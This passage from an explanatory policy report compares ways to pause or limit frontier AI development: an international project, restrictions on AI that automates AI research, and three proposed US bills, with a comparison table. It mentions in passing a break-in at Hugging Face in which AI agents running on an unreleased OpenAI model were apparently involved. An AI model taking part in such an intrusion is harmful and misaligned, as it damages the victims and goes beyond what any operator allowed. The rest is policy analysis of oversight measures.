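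Countries outside the project would have some reason not to exploit a pause. If they stayed below a limit on training and didn't attack members, they would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that didn't meet these conditions would lose AI-related trade. China could buy a stake but would not be a founding member. It might well refuse, as the Soviet Union did with the original Intelsat. The Soviet bloc set up its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971.

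### Limiting AI that does AI research

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for a narrower monopoly, in which an international project would control only very large training runs aimed at especially dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research and chip design. Companies could still develop other kinds of advanced AI, such as systems for forecasting or policy advice. In one version, companies would need permission for training runs above a set size, and the project's inspectors would either audit the models periodically during training or work inside the companies.

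If automated research would cause progress to suddenly accelerate, this limit protects the time for safety work when it is most at risk. It might also make other countries less eager to race, because they could still use many advanced systems. But Forethought recognizes that officials would have to identify all the dangerous abilities, and that outsiders might take a permitted model and train it to do forbidden research.

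A third difficulty is the draft treaty's threshold. The treaty applies only to models trained with more than 10^27 operations, but according to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that. The treaty would let the project change the threshold as algorithms improve, but lowering it would require the project to inspect many more developers.

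Another note in the series proposes that the US pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. The pause could help diplomacy, but it would cover only a third of a three-month correction round, so researchers would need longer to fix a serious fault.

The international plan's author has become more hesitant about it since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. Forethought still thinks it is worth working out the details in advance, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to act.

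### Separate companies under binding rules

Congress could leave the companies separate and give a regulator the power to stop them. In December 2026 it had three main proposals for doing so, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That version required independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Policy Gradients describes a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.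 Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for a regulator to say exactly why a model had failed.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would give testers more time with a finished model, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

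Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people in charge of AI research, in effect banning fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against others. The government would get emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

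A limit on growth would directly add time for safety work. CAISI could hold the companies just below the dangerous level until a foreign rival arrived. This could give them the same eight rounds as a patient national project in the earlier example, though fewer of those rounds would be on models near that level. CAISI would also have to guess where the level was.

Evaluators inside the companies could shorten rounds by finding faults earlier. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organizations for testing. If developers could choose and pay those organizations, the testers might worry that being too strict would lose them business.

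The president would still have a lot of influence, because the commerce secretary works for the president and could decline to block a model. But each company could stop on its own, a state could enforce its own laws, and a company could challenge an order it thought unjustified in court. These checks would be more likely to keep working under a careless president than a board inside a national project would. The June order against Anthropic already showed that the government can take a model offline quickly, so the bills would mainly add clearer rules and earlier access to evidence.

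| Arrangement | Who could order a pause | Who could see the evidence | What might stop a rival from using the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | The board or president; any technical employee briefly | Project staff, the board and auditors | Strong security, then a treaty |
| Allied partnership | Probably the US president | Companies, US officials and cleared allied testers | Joint control of chip supplies |
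| Forethought's international project | The US by vote; other founders through kill switches | Member governments | Benefits for countries that hold back, and loss of trade for others |
| Separate companies under the bills | The Commerce Department; each company for itself | Independent testers or government evaluators | Chip controls and security rules from other laws |

If rules slowed American developers, the US would need separate measures to stop China from using the delay. The think tank IFP recommends closing gaps in chip export controls, helping companies prevent distillation, and testing security standards for model weights in a government facility. It also wants the US to keep the option of international cooperation on automated AI research. The government could do all of this without merging the companies.

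Time is a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the worked example, those measures would take effect in the same month that the companies reached the dangerous level. The current Congress also ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
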